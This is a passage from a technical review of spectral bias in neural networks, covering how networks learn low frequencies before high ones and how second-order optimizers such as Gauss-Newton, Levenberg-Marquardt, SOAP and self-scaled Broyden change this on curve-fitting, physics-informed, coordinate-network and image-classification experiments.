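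Jiang and colleagues offer another explanation for Gauss-Newton's poor test results. They propose that it quickly finds the lazy-regime solution and stays near it, whereas a first-order method eventually moves away and learns better features. They therefore recommend starting with a second-order method and switching to a first-order one. Arbel and colleagues' results with small steps suggest that Gauss-Newton does not always stay near the lazy solution, and that initial scale and step size influence whether it does.

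## Curve-fitting experiments that measure when each frequency is learned

Researchers have little theory to predict the order in which a network learns frequencies when its features change during training, so they measure it directly. They train the network on a target made of waves with known frequencies and track how much error remains at each frequency.

### Measuring the error at each frequency

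The usual target is a sum of sine waves, sampled at n evenly spaced points. At intervals during training, the experimenter takes the discrete Fourier transform of the residual,

r̂(k) = (1/n) Σⱼ rⱼ e^(−2πijk/n),

where j runs from 0 to n − 1 and i is the imaginary unit. The size of r̂(k) is the error at frequency k, and plotting it against the training step gives one curve per frequency. On a logarithmic scale, a steeper curve means faster learning.

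Even spacing matters because it makes waves that complete a whole number of cycles over the grid perpendicular, so an error in one does not show up as an error in another. Ainslie and colleagues analyse a model that can adjust only the amplitudes of fixed sine waves. Gradient descent learns every frequency in this model at the same rate if the grid keeps the waves perpendicular. On other grids the waves interact, and the error at one frequency can rise temporarily. So if a network trained on an even grid learns low frequencies first, the grid is not the cause.

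The experimenter also has to control the amplitudes. Suppose a slow wave has amplitude 1, a fast wave has amplitude 0.1, and a network learns both at the same rate. Halfway through, the output contains the slow wave at amplitude 0.5 and the fast one at 0.05. On a plot, the network appears to have learned only the slow wave. Natural signals usually have larger amplitudes at low frequencies, so they create this impression even when the network has no spectral bias.

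The standard correction is to divide the error by the amplitude of the target,

Δ(k) = |r̂(k)| / |ŷ(k)|.

If the kernel is constant and its modes are waves, this ratio falls at a rate that does not depend on the wave's amplitude. But in a network that learns features, a larger wave contributes more to the gradient and may influence which features form. Some experiments therefore give higher frequencies larger amplitudes, so that any preference for large components would work against spectral bias.

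Dividing the error by the target's amplitude can mislead where that amplitude is nearly zero, because even a small error then becomes a large relative error. This happened in the Poisson experiments of Ainslie and colleagues, who also measured the training step at which the error at each frequency first came close to its final level. That step was nearly the same across the high frequencies in ordinary fully connected networks, but it varied by about a factor of ten in Fourier neural operators, which have separate trainable weights for each frequency.

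### The founding experiments

Two groups ran the first experiments of this kind in 2018 and 2019, with these targets and networks:

| Experiment | Frequencies | Amplitudes | Training points | Network | Optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahaman and colleagues, equal amplitudes | 5, 10, …, 50 | All 1 | 200 | ReLU, 6 layers of 256 units | Gradient descent |
| Rahaman and colleagues, rising amplitudes | 5, 10, …, 50 | 0.1 up to 1 | 200 | The same | Gradient descent |
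| Xu and colleagues, 2018 | 1, 3, 5 | 1, 2, 3 | 600 | tanh, 4 hidden layers of 100 to 200 units | Adam |
| Xu and colleagues, 2019 | 1, 3, 5 | All 1 | 201 | tanh, 1 hidden layer of 8,000 units | Adam |

Rahaman and colleagues plotted the network's amplitude at each frequency as a fraction of the target's, averaged over targets with random phases. The lower frequencies approached their full amplitude first in both settings, even when the target's amplitudes rose with frequency, making frequency 50 ten times as strong as frequency 5.

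This ratio ignores phase, so a wave with the right amplitude in the wrong position would get a perfect score. Xu and colleagues used Δ(k), which is sensitive to phase, and found the same order. In the 2018 experiment, they rounded the target to the nearest multiple of 2, which turned the curve into steps and added small peaks to its spectrum. The first four peaks still converged strictly from low to high frequency. In the 2019 experiment, which used equal amplitudes, the network fitted frequency 1 very quickly, frequency 3 much more slowly, and frequency 5 last.

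These results show that a network can learn low frequencies first even when higher ones have moderately larger amplitudes, but this order may not hold when the difference is larger. *Understanding training and generalization in deep learning by Fourier analysis* (2018) found that a network with small initial weights learned low frequencies before high ones when fitting the brightness along one line of an image. It also describes more complicated training behaviour for targets in which high frequencies dominate.

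The result also depends on the coordinate used to measure frequency. Rahaman and colleagues placed 1,000 training points along a closed curve in the plane and defined waves of frequency 20 to 200 along it. The network received only the two coordinates of each point. The bias was strong when the curve was a circle, but the network learned the high frequencies more easily when the curve was a flower with many petals. The petals make the inputs oscillate, so a function that varies fairly slowly across the plane can vary quickly along the curve.

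### Noise at chosen frequencies

Rahaman and colleagues also tested whether the learning order affects predictions. They took images of two MNIST digits, labelled them 0 and 1, and added a wave β sin(k‖x‖) to each label, where ‖x‖ is the length of the vector of pixel values. They trained the network on these noisy labels and computed the validation loss by comparing its outputs with the clean labels of other images.

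The network fitted low-frequency noise early, along with the digits, so the best validation loss got worse as the noise amplitude β increased. With high-frequency noise, the validation loss fell to a minimum early in training and then rose. This minimum hardly depended on β, because gradient descent had learned the digits by then but not yet the noise.

To confirm this explanation, Rahaman and colleagues needed a way to define the spectrum of a function of 784 pixels. They used the eigenfunctions of a Gaussian kernel on the images, which resemble waves of increasing frequency, and added noise to the labels mainly along the higher-frequency ones. The network's spectrum matched that of the clean labels after about 200 steps, when the validation loss was lowest. The validation set was the training images with their clean labels, so this loss measures how much noise the network has memorised,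 not its error on new images. They did not test a second-order optimizer, but the linear theory predicts that Gauss-Newton would fit the noise as fast as the digits.

The same preference for low frequencies is harmful when the signal has a high frequency. Xu and colleagues (2019) trained a network on the parity function of ten inputs, each equal to 1 or −1. The output is the product of the inputs, so changing any one input flips the output's sign. The training set contained 200 of the 1,024 possible inputs. With so few points, the sampled function appeared to have low-frequency components that the full function lacks, an effect called aliasing. The trained network generalised badly, and its spectrum was wrong at almost every frequency. Xu and colleagues attribute the failure to the network fitting the false low frequencies first.

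### Measuring frequency in image classifiers

A full Fourier transform of a real image classifier is impossible to compute. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a grid with only two values for each would contain 2^3072 images.

Xu and colleagues (2019) used smoothing to approximately separate low and high frequencies. For each training image, they averaged the labels of all the images, giving more weight to nearby ones. They treated this average as the low-frequency part of the labels and the remainder as the high-frequency part, and split the network's outputs in the same way. The relative error fell much faster for the low-frequency part than for the high-frequency part in a fully connected network on MNIST, and in a small convolutional network and the much larger VGG16 on CIFAR-10.

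This test did not control the amplitude of each frequency. When Xu and colleagues measured the labels' spectrum along the direction in which the images vary most, low frequencies dominated in both data sets. The network could therefore have learned the low-frequency part faster partly because its amplitude was larger.

In *Spectral Bias in Practice* (2022), Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs avoided this problem by adding waves of known frequency and equal strength to the labels. They took a share S of the probability from the correct class and spread it equally over all the classes, with S varying as a sine wave with the norm of the image's pixel vector. They then subtracted the validation loss on these altered labels from the validation loss on clean ones. The difference falls while the model learns the classes and rises once it begins to fit the wave. Its lowest value is higher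 for models that fit the wave more readily.

Image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 fitted very low-frequency waves almost immediately but never fitted the highest frequencies in 250 passes through the data. Wider networks learned a given frequency more easily, although the constant-kernel theory does not predict that extra width weakens the bias.

This method requires training a new model for each frequency, so Fridovich-Keil and colleagues also developed one that works on models that are already trained. They blended one validation image into another, usually in 50 to 100 steps, and recorded the predicted probabilities at each step. The Fourier transform of that sequence is one-dimensional and easy to compute. They then measured the share of the transform's total magnitude that lay above a fixed frequency. When they tested the method on label functions of known frequency, the share rose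 with that frequency, as it should.

On CIFAR-10 they used 2,000 pairs of images from the same class and 9,000 pairs from different classes. As training went on, the function became higher-frequency between classes but lower-frequency within each class. More accurate models had a larger gap between the two. The gap also widened when Fridovich-Keil and colleagues improved accuracy in other ways:

- training on more images;
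- using better data augmentation, which trains on altered copies of the images;
- training a new model on the predictions of an earlier one with the same architecture.

Mixup, a form of augmentation, trains on blends of two images. Mild blending widened the gap and raised accuracy, while strong blending narrowed it and lowered accuracy.

The pattern was less uniform on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Frequencies between classes rose during training in all the models, but within classes they fell in some architectures and rose slowly in others. A standard 50-layer residual network had higher frequencies within classes with more varied pictures.

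These findings show that lower-frequency functions do not always generalise better. A good classifier's output must change sharply at class boundaries and stay steady elsewhere. However, frequency and accuracy changed together in these experiments, which does not establish that the frequencies caused the accuracy. Blends of two photographs are also unlike natural images, so a model may behave differently on them.

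### High frequencies left over from initialisation

In *How You Start Matters for Generalization*, Ramasinghe, MacDonald and colleagues (2022) fitted networks with ReLU, Gaussian and sinusoidal activations to a sum of six sine waves of equal amplitude. All three types learned the low frequencies first, but this spectral bias did not guarantee a smooth fit.

In one experiment, a ReLU network with ordinary random initial weights was trained on samples of sin(πx) taken one unit apart. It passed through the points and recovered the slow wave between them. A second network of the same kind was trained first on sin(10πx) and then on the original points. It reached zero training error by adding the slow wave, but it kept the fast one, so its predictions between the points were poor.

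The training data gave the network no reason to remove the fast wave. The function sin(10πx) has the same value at any two points one unit apart, so on the training points it looks like a constant. Linear theory predicts the same outcome. The earlier formulas assumed that the output starts at zero. If it starts at another function f₀ and the kernel stays constant, training ends at

f(x) = f₀(x) + K(x,X)K⁻¹(y − f₀(X)).

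The correction depends only on the values of f₀ at the training inputs X, so any part of f₀ that is zero at those inputs remains in the final function. Exact Gauss-Newton converges to the same final function, so equalising the learning speeds would not remove leftover high frequencies.

Activation functions affect these results partly by changing the function the network computes before training. With a standard initialisation, a network with Gaussian activations began with high frequencies in its output and ended with an erratic curve. When the initial weights were much smaller, it began without those frequencies and recovered the slow wave.

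Ramasinghe and colleagues trained nine image classification architectures on randomly shuffled labels, which forces the function to change rapidly between similar images, and then on the correct labels. Every model reached 100 per cent training accuracy but had lower test accuracy than when trained from an ordinary initialization. On CIFAR-10, the drop ranged from 5.8 percentage points for DenseNet (86.7 to 80.9 per cent) to 37.4 points for ConvMixer (86.7 to 49.3 per cent). Test accuracy also fell for all nine models on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which have more classes.

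The sine-wave test isolates the effect of frequency better than the image test, because training on random labels also changes the size of the weights and the features in the hidden layers, and either change could reduce accuracy. Both tests show that gradient descent can fit the training data perfectly and still generalise badly, despite its bias towards low frequencies.

### Comparing gradient descent with Gauss-Newton

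Jiang and colleagues used the frequency-by-frequency measurement to compare optimizers directly. Their target was

u(x) = ⅓ [sin(3πx − 1) + 2 sin(5πx − 2) + 3 sin(7πx − 3)],

sampled at 100 evenly spaced points between 0 and 1. The amplitudes rise with frequency, so a preference for large components could not produce a low-to-high order. The network had two layers, a width of 80 and tanh activations. They compared stochastic gradient descent, Levenberg-Marquardt with μ = 0.5 and μ = 0.1, and Gauss-Newton, all with a learning rate of 0.01. Each batch contained all 100 points, so the first of these methods was ordinary gradient descent.

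Under gradient descent, the errors at the first ten frequencies fell at clearly different speeds. Under Gauss-Newton they fell exponentially at a nearly uniform rate, and Levenberg-Marquardt came closer to Gauss-Newton with the smaller μ. These results agree with the predicted rates of λ for gradient descent, λ/(λ + μ) for Levenberg-Marquardt and 1 for Gauss-Newton. In theory, Gauss-Newton at this learning rate removes 1 per cent of every error at each step, so a hundredfold reduction takes about 460 steps.

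The shared learning rate of 0.01 doesn't make the overall speeds comparable, because gradient descent might remain stable at a much higher rate. But under the constant-kernel theory, changing the rate speeds up or slows down learning at every frequency by the same factor, so the relative spread in speed across frequencies is a fair comparison.

The target's three waves complete 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 cycles over the interval, but the discrete transform has only whole-number frequencies. The target also rises by about 2.06 from one end of the interval to the other, which is equivalent to a jump in the transform. Both effects spread the three waves over neighbouring frequencies, so the ten curves do not correspond to ten separate waves. The spreading does not change the rate predicted for Gauss-Newton, but under gradient descent and Levenberg-Marquardt each curve may combine several kernel modes.

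The second-order methods kept their advantage only up to a fairly clear boundary in the error curves, after which preconditioning stopped helping much. Jiang and colleagues interpret this boundary as the point where the network leaves the lazy regime and the linear approximation behind the predicted rates stops being accurate. They infer this from the error curves, not from the kernel itself. The numerical cutoff in the pseudo-inverse could produce a similar slowdown in Gauss-Newton.

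A second test used a function of two variables that is constant within regions and jumps between them, so its amplitudes fall slowly as frequency increases. Jiang and colleagues sampled 1,600 points and trained in batches of 400. Gauss-Newton again reduced the errors at the first ten frequencies at similar rates, even though a step computed from one batch can worsen the fit to the others.

Their Poisson test was less direct, with only one frequency in each run. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 256 units to solve the equation on a square, choosing source terms so that the solution was sin(πnx) sin(πny) for n = 1, 2 or 3. They used stochastic gradient descent, Adam and Levenberg-Marquardt with μ = 0.1. They did not test Gauss-Newton, which they report can be unstable at a fixed learning rate when undamped.

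Stochastic gradient descent and Adam reduced the training loss quickly at first, while Levenberg-Marquardt started more slowly. As the frequency rose, however, Levenberg-Marquardt did increasingly better than Adam. Its loss fell at a similar rate for all three values of n, which supports the theory. The heights of the loss curves are hard to compare because the optimizers used different learning rates, from 0.001 to 0.1, and the size of the source varied with n. The solutions had equal amplitudes, but the source depends on second derivatives, so it was nine times as large for n = 3 as for n = 1, and its square was 81 times as large.

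The curve-fitting tests show the order and speed of learning on small, known targets. They measure error only at the training points, so they do not show whether Gauss-Newton predicts better or worse than gradient descent between those points. They also provide little evidence about large models. Jiang and colleagues computed exact Gauss-Newton steps only for their simplest networks, because each step required building the full Jacobian and finding its singular value decomposition.

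## Benchmarks on differential equations and signals, where high frequencies are wanted

A network that solves a differential equation or stores a picture has to reproduce fine detail, so researchers working on these tasks treat spectral bias as a defect. Much of the evidence for second-order optimizers comes from this work.

A physics-informed network takes a position and a time as inputs and outputs an approximate solution u at that point. It needs no examples of the solution. The optimizer picks points in the domain, differentiates the network's output there, and reduces the amount by which that output violates the equation. For an equation Du = g, where D is a differential operator, the main part of the loss is

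L(θ) = (1/2N) Σᵢ |Du_θ(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ)|².

Further terms penalise errors on the boundary and at the starting time.

A coordinate network stores a signal in its weights. For a picture, the inputs are the two coordinates of a pixel and the output is its colour. The same method works for sounds, videos and three-dimensional shapes.

Noise matters less in both cases. The physics-informed loss compares the network with an exact formula at as many points as the user wants. A picture's pixels may be noisy, but a coordinate network usually has to reproduce them as they are.

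### How derivatives change the learning speeds

Suppose D takes p derivatives and the kernel modes are waves. Since p derivatives multiply a wave of frequency k by a factor proportional to k^p, an error eₖ in the solution adds a term proportional to k^(2p)|eₖ|² to the loss, and gradient descent removes the error at a rate proportional to

λₖ k^(2p),

where λₖ is the kernel eigenvalue for ordinary regression. *An operator preconditioning perspective on training in physics-informed machine learning* (2023) gives the general version: the speed of gradient descent depends on the conditioning of D\*D combined with the kernel, where D\* is the adjoint of D.

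For exponentially falling eigenvalues, as can occur with tanh, the relative rates are as follows, taking λₖ = e^(−k).

| Frequency k | Loss on values (p = 0) | Loss on first derivatives (p = 1) | Loss on second derivatives (p = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.29 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.0045 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 8.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.00033 |

With second derivatives in the loss, the network learns frequency 4 fastest, and frequency 10 slightly faster than frequency 1. It still learns frequency 20 about 1,100 times more slowly than frequency 1, but in ordinary regression it would learn it 180 million times more slowly. Derivatives in the loss can offset part of the spectral bias and reverse the order among the low frequencies.

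*Numerical analysis of physics-informed neural networks and related models* (2024) restates the general result and attributes the difficulty of training entirely to D\*D. This fits a kernel whose eigenvalues are nearly equal, because then only k^(2p) makes the speeds unequal, and the lowest frequencies are the slowest. In the table, however, frequency 20 is slow because of the kernel.

Dolean measured the offsetting effect with 64 ordinary ReLU features and a target made of ten equal waves. Replacing the loss on the function's values with an energy loss based on its slope cut the ratio of longest to shortest learning time from 190,000 to 2.2. The lowest and highest frequencies were then learned slowly. The simple formula does not predict this ratio because the waves are not exact kernel modes in this model.

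For a linear equation, the residual at frequency k is the solution error eₖ times a fixed factor. When the Jacobian has full rank, exact Gauss-Newton reduces the residual at the same rate at every frequency, so it does the same for the solution error, whatever the order of the equation.

### Levenberg-Marquardt and later solvers

In 2024, Bonfanti and colleagues compared Levenberg-Marquardt with Adam and L-BFGS on tanh networks with five hidden layers of 20 units each. Adam usually ran for 100,000 steps and Levenberg-Marquardt for 1,000.

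On a Poisson equation whose solution contains high frequencies, Adam reached a reasonable answer only with Fourier features, which give the network sines and cosines of its inputs in place of the raw coordinates. Levenberg-Marquardt had a much lower error without them, and adding them lowered it further. The second test was a convection equation, which describes a wave that travels at speed β and oscillates faster as β grows. Earlier researchers using Adam had solved it only up to β = 20, even when they raised β gradually during training. Levenberg-Marquardt solved it accurately at β = 100 after 5,000 steps, without raising β gradually.

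The advantage extended to nonlinear equations. On Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow, Adam and L-BFGS reached a relative error of about 10⁻³ and Levenberg-Marquardt about 10⁻⁵, within a short running time. Levenberg-Marquardt also found a reasonable solution for flow behind a cylinder, using a training scheme that fits earlier times before later ones.

These networks were tiny. One with two inputs and one output has about 1,800 parameters, so JᵀJ has only about 3 million entries. Bonfanti and colleagues suggested dividing the domain among many small networks, or solving for each step iteratively without storing the matrix. Dolean, Heinlein and Kapoor (2025) observed that dividing the domain into overlapping pieces makes most blocks of the Gauss-Newton matrix zero, so the matrix is much easier to store.

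Energy natural gradient descent, which Müller and Zeinhofer introduced in 2023, chooses the parameter step whose effect on the function best matches the ideal step in the energy of the physical problem. Dolean showed in 2026 that for a model linear in its parameters, this amounts to preconditioning with the exact matrix of energy interactions between features. Dolean's preconditioner for local ReLU features, which includes the interactions between neighbours, approximates that matrix with little computation. As the number of neighbourhoods in a one-dimensional Poisson problem grew from 16 to 64, the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue rose from 108 to 1,677 without the preconditioner and stayed near 14 with it. This problem is much simpler than a nonlinear equation solved by a deep network.

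### Four optimizers on the Korteweg-de Vries equation

The most detailed comparison of optimizers is by Khodakarami and colleagues. Their main test was the Korteweg-de Vries equation, which describes waves in shallow water:

u_t + u u_x + 0.022² u_xxx = 0,

where the subscripts denote derivatives. The starting wave, cos(πx), steepens and begins to split into narrow pulses, so the solution gains high frequencies over time. They compared tanh with a sine activation known as SIREN. "Relative error" in the table is the size of the error divided by the size of the true solution.

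| Optimizer | Activation | Relative error | Relative error in Barron norm | Time to converge | Time to 1% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | tanh | 0.25 | 0.16 | 3 min | Never |
| Adam, then L-BFGS | tanh | 0.081 | 0.041 | 16 min | Never |
| SOAP | tanh | 0.00071 | 0.00056 | 24 min | 2.0 min |
| Self-scaled Broyden | tanh | 8.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 42 min | 1.3 min |
| Adam | sine | 0.064 | 0.011 | 36 min | Never |
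| Adam, then L-BFGS | sine | 0.0018 | 0.0013 | 39 min | 17 min |
| SOAP | sine | 0.00011 | 0.000059 | 26 min | 6.6 min |
| Self-scaled Broyden | sine | 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 94 min | 1.3 min |

Khodakarami and colleagues report that SOAP's error is about three orders of magnitude lower than Adam's, and that self-scaled Broyden's is about three orders of magnitude lower than SOAP's. These are fair roundings of the tabulated ratios, which are 350 for the first comparison and 810 for the second with tanh, and 600 and 1,400 with sine.

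Their claim that self-scaled Broyden needs similar or less time than SOAP is less accurate. Self-scaled Broyden passed 1 per cent error sooner, but it took 1.75 times as long to converge with tanh and 3.7 times as long with sine. It also trained a network of only 12,900 parameters, compared with about 40,000 for the others, so each step needed less computation. A full curvature matrix has 166 million entries for the smaller network and 1.6 billion for the larger one.

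The Barron norm measures how much a function oscillates. It adds up the sizes of the Fourier components, each multiplied by its frequency:

‖u‖_B = ∫ |k| |ũ(k)| dk.

The norm of Adam's solution was below the true norm, and the gap grew as the wave evolved, which means the solution lacked high frequencies. L-BFGS narrowed the gap, and SOAP and self-scaled Broyden matched the true norm closely.

Khodakarami and colleagues also compared the first four statistical moments of the solution's values at each time: mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis, which is large when a few values are extreme. Adam with tanh roughly recovered the mean and variance but not the skewness or kurtosis, while SOAP and self-scaled Broyden recovered all four. They treat the higher moments as indicators of high-frequency content, but the two are only loosely related. Over whole periods, sin(x) and sin(10x) take the same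 values equally often, so all their moments are equal. Skewness and kurtosis are useful for checking whether the network has reproduced the narrow pulses, but they don't measure the error at each frequency.

Khodakarami and colleagues computed frequency-weighted errors by multiplying the squared error at each frequency k by 1, k² or k⁴ and then summing. The k⁴ sum depends mostly on fine detail. With tanh, replacing Adam with SOAP reduced the square roots of these sums by factors of about 340, 220 and 300, respectively. So SOAP's final advantage was, surprisingly, about as large for the coarse structure as for the fine detail. The nonlinear term u u_x could explain this, because it mixes frequencies, so an error in the fine structure also distorts the coarse structure.

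### Other equations

Khodakarami and colleagues controlled frequency more directly with a wave equation for a string that starts at rest and has one end moved as a sum of sine waves with chosen frequencies. The relative errors for tanh networks were as follows.

| Driving frequencies | Adam | SOAP | Self-scaled Broyden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0051 | 0.0012 | 4.3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10 | 0.087 | 0.0013 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
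| 1, 5, 10, 20 | 0.84 | 0.0014 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1, 5, 10, 20, 40 | 1.00 | 0.040 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ |

A relative error of 1 is no better than predicting zero everywhere, so Adam failed completely on the last problem. It also failed there with sine activations. Self-scaled Broyden was by far the most accurate throughout and solved even the high-frequency last problem, but its error there was 700 times its error on the low-frequency first problem.

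The third equation, a steady reaction-diffusion problem, had a solution with a single moderate frequency, sin(3πx)cos(3πy). The network received periodic features that already included the waves needed to represent this solution, so the problem mainly tested general optimization. With tanh activations, SOAP's error was less than half of Adam's, and self-scaled Broyden reached an error of 1.3 × 10⁻⁶. With sine activations, SOAP's error was four times Adam's.

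On the Korteweg-de Vries equation, the activation function mattered more under stronger optimizers, contrary to the claim that it matters less. Switching from tanh to sine divided the final error by 3.9 under Adam, 6.7 under SOAP and 11.5 under self-scaled Broyden. The claim fits the early part of training better. Under self-scaled Broyden, the errors in the moments fell at similar speeds for both activations until the tanh network levelled off and the sine network kept improving. In the hardest wave problem, the benefit of sine did shrink, from a factor of 9.3 under SOAP to 2.6 under self-scaled Broyden.

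### Neural operators

A neural operator learns a map between functions, such as from the forces on a structure to its motion, so it can handle new inputs without retraining. Khodakarami and colleagues trained four kinds of neural operator to reconstruct photographs of a supersonic air jet from versions that kept only one pixel in eight along each axis. Even when the operators were trained with SOAP, the reconstructions were too smooth.

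Adding a loss term that compares the energy in each frequency band reduced the Fourier neural operator's error in the energy spectrum from 0.087 to 0.026, but slightly raised its error in the picture itself, from 0.052 to 0.056. A convolutional operator showed the same pattern.

This blurring may come mainly from the squared-error loss rather than from slow learning. Many fine patterns are consistent with the same coarse input, and the prediction with the smallest expected squared error is their average, which is smooth, so even a perfect optimizer would produce a blurred picture. The extra loss term restores a realistic amount of fine detail, but the coarse input may not determine where that detail belongs, which would explain why the picture error did not improve.

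In the second task, the operators predicted how the roof of a six-storey building moves in an earthquake, after training on 100 records. SOAP trained one architecture that never converged with Adam. A DeepONet combines a network for the input function with one for the output coordinate. With sine activations, its displacement error was 0.0015 when trained with Adam and 0.0008 with SOAP. But SOAP gave a higher error in the logarithm of the energy spectrum, at 0.126 compared with Adam's 0.097, and in acceleration, which depends more on high frequencies than displacement does.

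Khodakarami and colleagues could not get self-scaled Broyden to work for neural operators. They point out that these models are larger, train on mini-batches and often use single-precision arithmetic, all of which make curvature estimates less reliable.

### Optimization or representation

Khodakarami and colleagues conclude that spectral bias comes mainly from optimization and only secondarily from what a network can represent. The Korteweg-de Vries results strongly support this in one case. Self-scaled Broyden found an accurate solution with a tanh network a third the size of the one Adam failed on, so limited network capacity cannot explain Adam's failure.

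The conclusion is harder to defend as a general rule, because the architecture affects how difficult the optimization is. In Dolean's analysis, each frequency's learning speed depends on two factors, one set by the features and the loss, the other by the preconditioner. Changing either can equalise the speeds. Architecture also affected the final accuracy under the best optimizer. On the reaction-diffusion problem, self-scaled Broyden reached 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ with a tanh network but only 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ with an equally large Kolmogorov-Arnold network, which learns the shape of its activation functions.

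Some failures occur only because the model cannot represent the required frequencies. Ainslie and colleagues trained a model that could adjust only 32 sine waves. Every other wave has a kernel eigenvalue of exactly zero, so neither gradient descent nor Gauss-Newton can learn it. The training data also matter. They trained a deep linear network with Adam to solve a Poisson equation, and errors remained at high frequencies when the source terms were smooth. The same kind of network learned the solution to within rounding error when the source terms contained all frequencies equally.

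### Storing pictures and scenes

Coordinate networks are usually small enough to train with second-order methods. *Curvature-Aware Training for Coordinate Networks* (Saratchandran, Chng and colleagues, 2023) compared L-BFGS with Adam, measuring quality by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). Every extra 20 decibels (dB) of PSNR means a tenfold smaller typical pixel error.

After one second of training on a photograph, a sine network reached 35.8 dB with L-BFGS and 22.9 dB with Adam. Overall, L-BFGS converged about five times as fast. With ReLU, Adam was faster. L-BFGS estimates curvature from changes in the gradient. The slope of a ReLU jumps, which makes the curvature of the loss discontinuous, so these changes are a poor guide to the next step.

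On a small network, L-BFGS used about 1.06 GB of memory, the same as Adam, and took 0.005 seconds per step, compared with Adam's 0.002. Full BFGS needed 4.9 GB and half a second per step. The advantage of L-BFGS disappeared for large networks, so Saratchandran and colleagues divided a two-million-pixel image into 200 patches, each with its own network. L-BFGS then converged about 14 times as fast as Adam. However, L-BFGS needed all of a network's training points at every step, and versions using random batches did worse than Adam.

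Podorozhny (2026), in *Blockwise Stabilized Adaptive Cubic Regularization with Subsolvers via Recurrence*, uses the exact Hessian within each weight matrix or bias vector. Unlike Gauss-Newton, this includes negative curvature. The basic version adds a penalty proportional to the cube of the step length, which works like damping that grows with the step. The most accurate version, ARC-φ₁, multiplies the gradient along a direction of curvature λ by

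(1 − e^(−hλ))/λ.

This is close to 1/λ, Newton's step, when hλ is large, and close to h, gradient descent, when hλ is small. On a quadratic loss, one such step removes a fraction 1 − e^(−hλ) of the error, so directions with curvature well above 1/h converge at nearly equal speeds, while flatter ones still converge slowly.

The main test used FINER, a coordinate network whose activation is a sine that oscillates faster for larger inputs. It had about 199,000 parameters and stored climate-model images of 240 × 240 pixels. On one image, the results were:

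| Optimizer | Best PSNR | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| L-BFGS | 7.3 dB | Stuck near the start |
| AdaCubic, a cubic method with diagonal curvature | 46.4 dB | 1.8 hours |
| SOAP | 77.7 dB | Within a 2-hour comparison |
| Adam, tuned | 78.2 dB | 44 minutes |
| ARC-φ₁ | 133.5 dB | 4.8 hours |

ARC-φ₁ passed Adam's best result after 32 minutes. Over 20 images, it averaged 131.5 dB, compared with 72.8 dB for Adam, with one random seed per image.

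The size of the gap has little to do with spectral bias. Podorozhny found that Adam's remaining error in FINER was mostly at low frequencies, and that Adam's rescaling had left the curvatures fairly even. But the loss had strong negative curvature, and Adam settled near a saddle point, where the loss curves up in some directions and down in others. On ordinary sine networks, whose losses lack this problem, tuned Adam matched the second-order methods. When repairing clipped audio, Adam reached the required accuracy with 1/46 of the gradient computations that the basic cubic method needed.

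The optimizer stores L vectors for each large block instead of forming the Hessian, so its memory use grows in proportion to the number of parameters. In a super-resolution network of 91 million parameters, the largest block had 88.5 million weights. With L = 10, the vectors for that block take about 3.5 GB in single precision, whereas its full Hessian would have nearly 8 × 10¹⁵ entries.

Such accuracy has no practical value for ordinary pictures, since an 8-bit image needs only about 48 dB. A 16-bit scientific data set needs about 96 dB, and Podorozhny argues that a network above that level can replace the data set for resampling onto other grids and computing derivatives. However, PSNR at the training pixels does not measure accuracy between them. In Ramasinghe and colleagues' sine-wave experiment, a network matched every training point but oscillated wildly in between.

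### Changing the network instead

Fourier features and sine activations also help networks learn high frequencies faster, and they work with any optimizer. But the user has to choose a frequency range, and a poor choice can increase the error. On the wave equation with a driving frequency of 1, SOAP's error nearly doubled when the sine network used its standard frequency scale of 30 instead of 5. Sine networks also need careful initial weights, and Saratchandran and colleagues warn that Fourier-type input features can produce noisy derivatives. Second-order optimizers avoid these choices but need more memory and computation per step, and usually the full training set. Combining the two approaches often improves results further, as with Fourier features and Levenberg-Marquardt on the Poisson equation, or sine activations and self-scaled Broyden on the Korteweg-de Vries equation. But on the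 reaction-diffusion problem, sine activations made self-scaled Broyden's error nearly five times larger, and activations with trainable slopes, which helped Adam, brought no significant gain with SOAP or self-scaled Broyden.

### Why noisy samples are a different problem

Khodakarami and colleagues ran their physics-informed experiments without sensor data, so the equation and its boundary conditions determined every frequency of the solution. Fitting high frequencies faster could therefore only bring the network closer to the true solution. But when labels are noisy, fitting all frequencies equally fast removes the benefit of early stopping.

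Adding noisy sensors to a physics-informed network would not fully reproduce that situation either, because the equation also constrains the answer. Suppose the sensors report a false wave of frequency k and amplitude n, while the equation, −u″ = 0 at that frequency, requires none. If both terms have equal weight in the loss, the best amplitude a minimises (a − n)² + k⁴a², so

a = n/(1 + k⁴).

At k = 3, only about 1 per cent of the false wave remains, whichever optimizer finds the minimum. Ordinary classifiers and regression models have no such equation to filter out the noise.

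Saratchandran and colleagues came closer to testing predictions on new data when they trained networks on images of a scene and rendered it from new viewpoints. Averaged over one set of scenes, L-BFGS reached 22.0 dB in 890 seconds and Adam reached 20.8 dB in 5,324 seconds. But those scenes were computer-generated, so the training images had no camera noise that L-BFGS could fit.

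## Experiments on image classification and delayed generalisation

Second-order optimizers have fallen short most clearly in image classification. In several experiments, they reduced the training loss much faster than gradient descent at first, but the trained networks made worse predictions on new images. Researchers have proposed several explanations, but only one directly concerns spectral bias, namely that networks trained this way no longer learn low frequencies before high ones.

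### Whitened images and a small convolutional network

In 2021, Wadia and colleagues tested their theorem that whitening removes information a network needs to generalise. They drew subsets of many sizes from CIFAR-10 and made three versions of each: the original images, images whitened with a transformation computed from the training images alone, and images whitened with one computed from the training, validation and test images together.

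They then trained a three-layer fully connected network on each copy until it reached a fixed training accuracy. When the whitening included the test images and there were fewer images than input coordinates, test accuracy was no better than chance, as the theorem predicts. Whitening with the training images alone lowered test accuracy less, but it recovered only gradually as the subsets grew. A 20 per cent gap remained even at the largest size, which had roughly ten times as many images as coordinates. However, whitening reduced the number of passes through the data by a factor of about 100 on large subsets.

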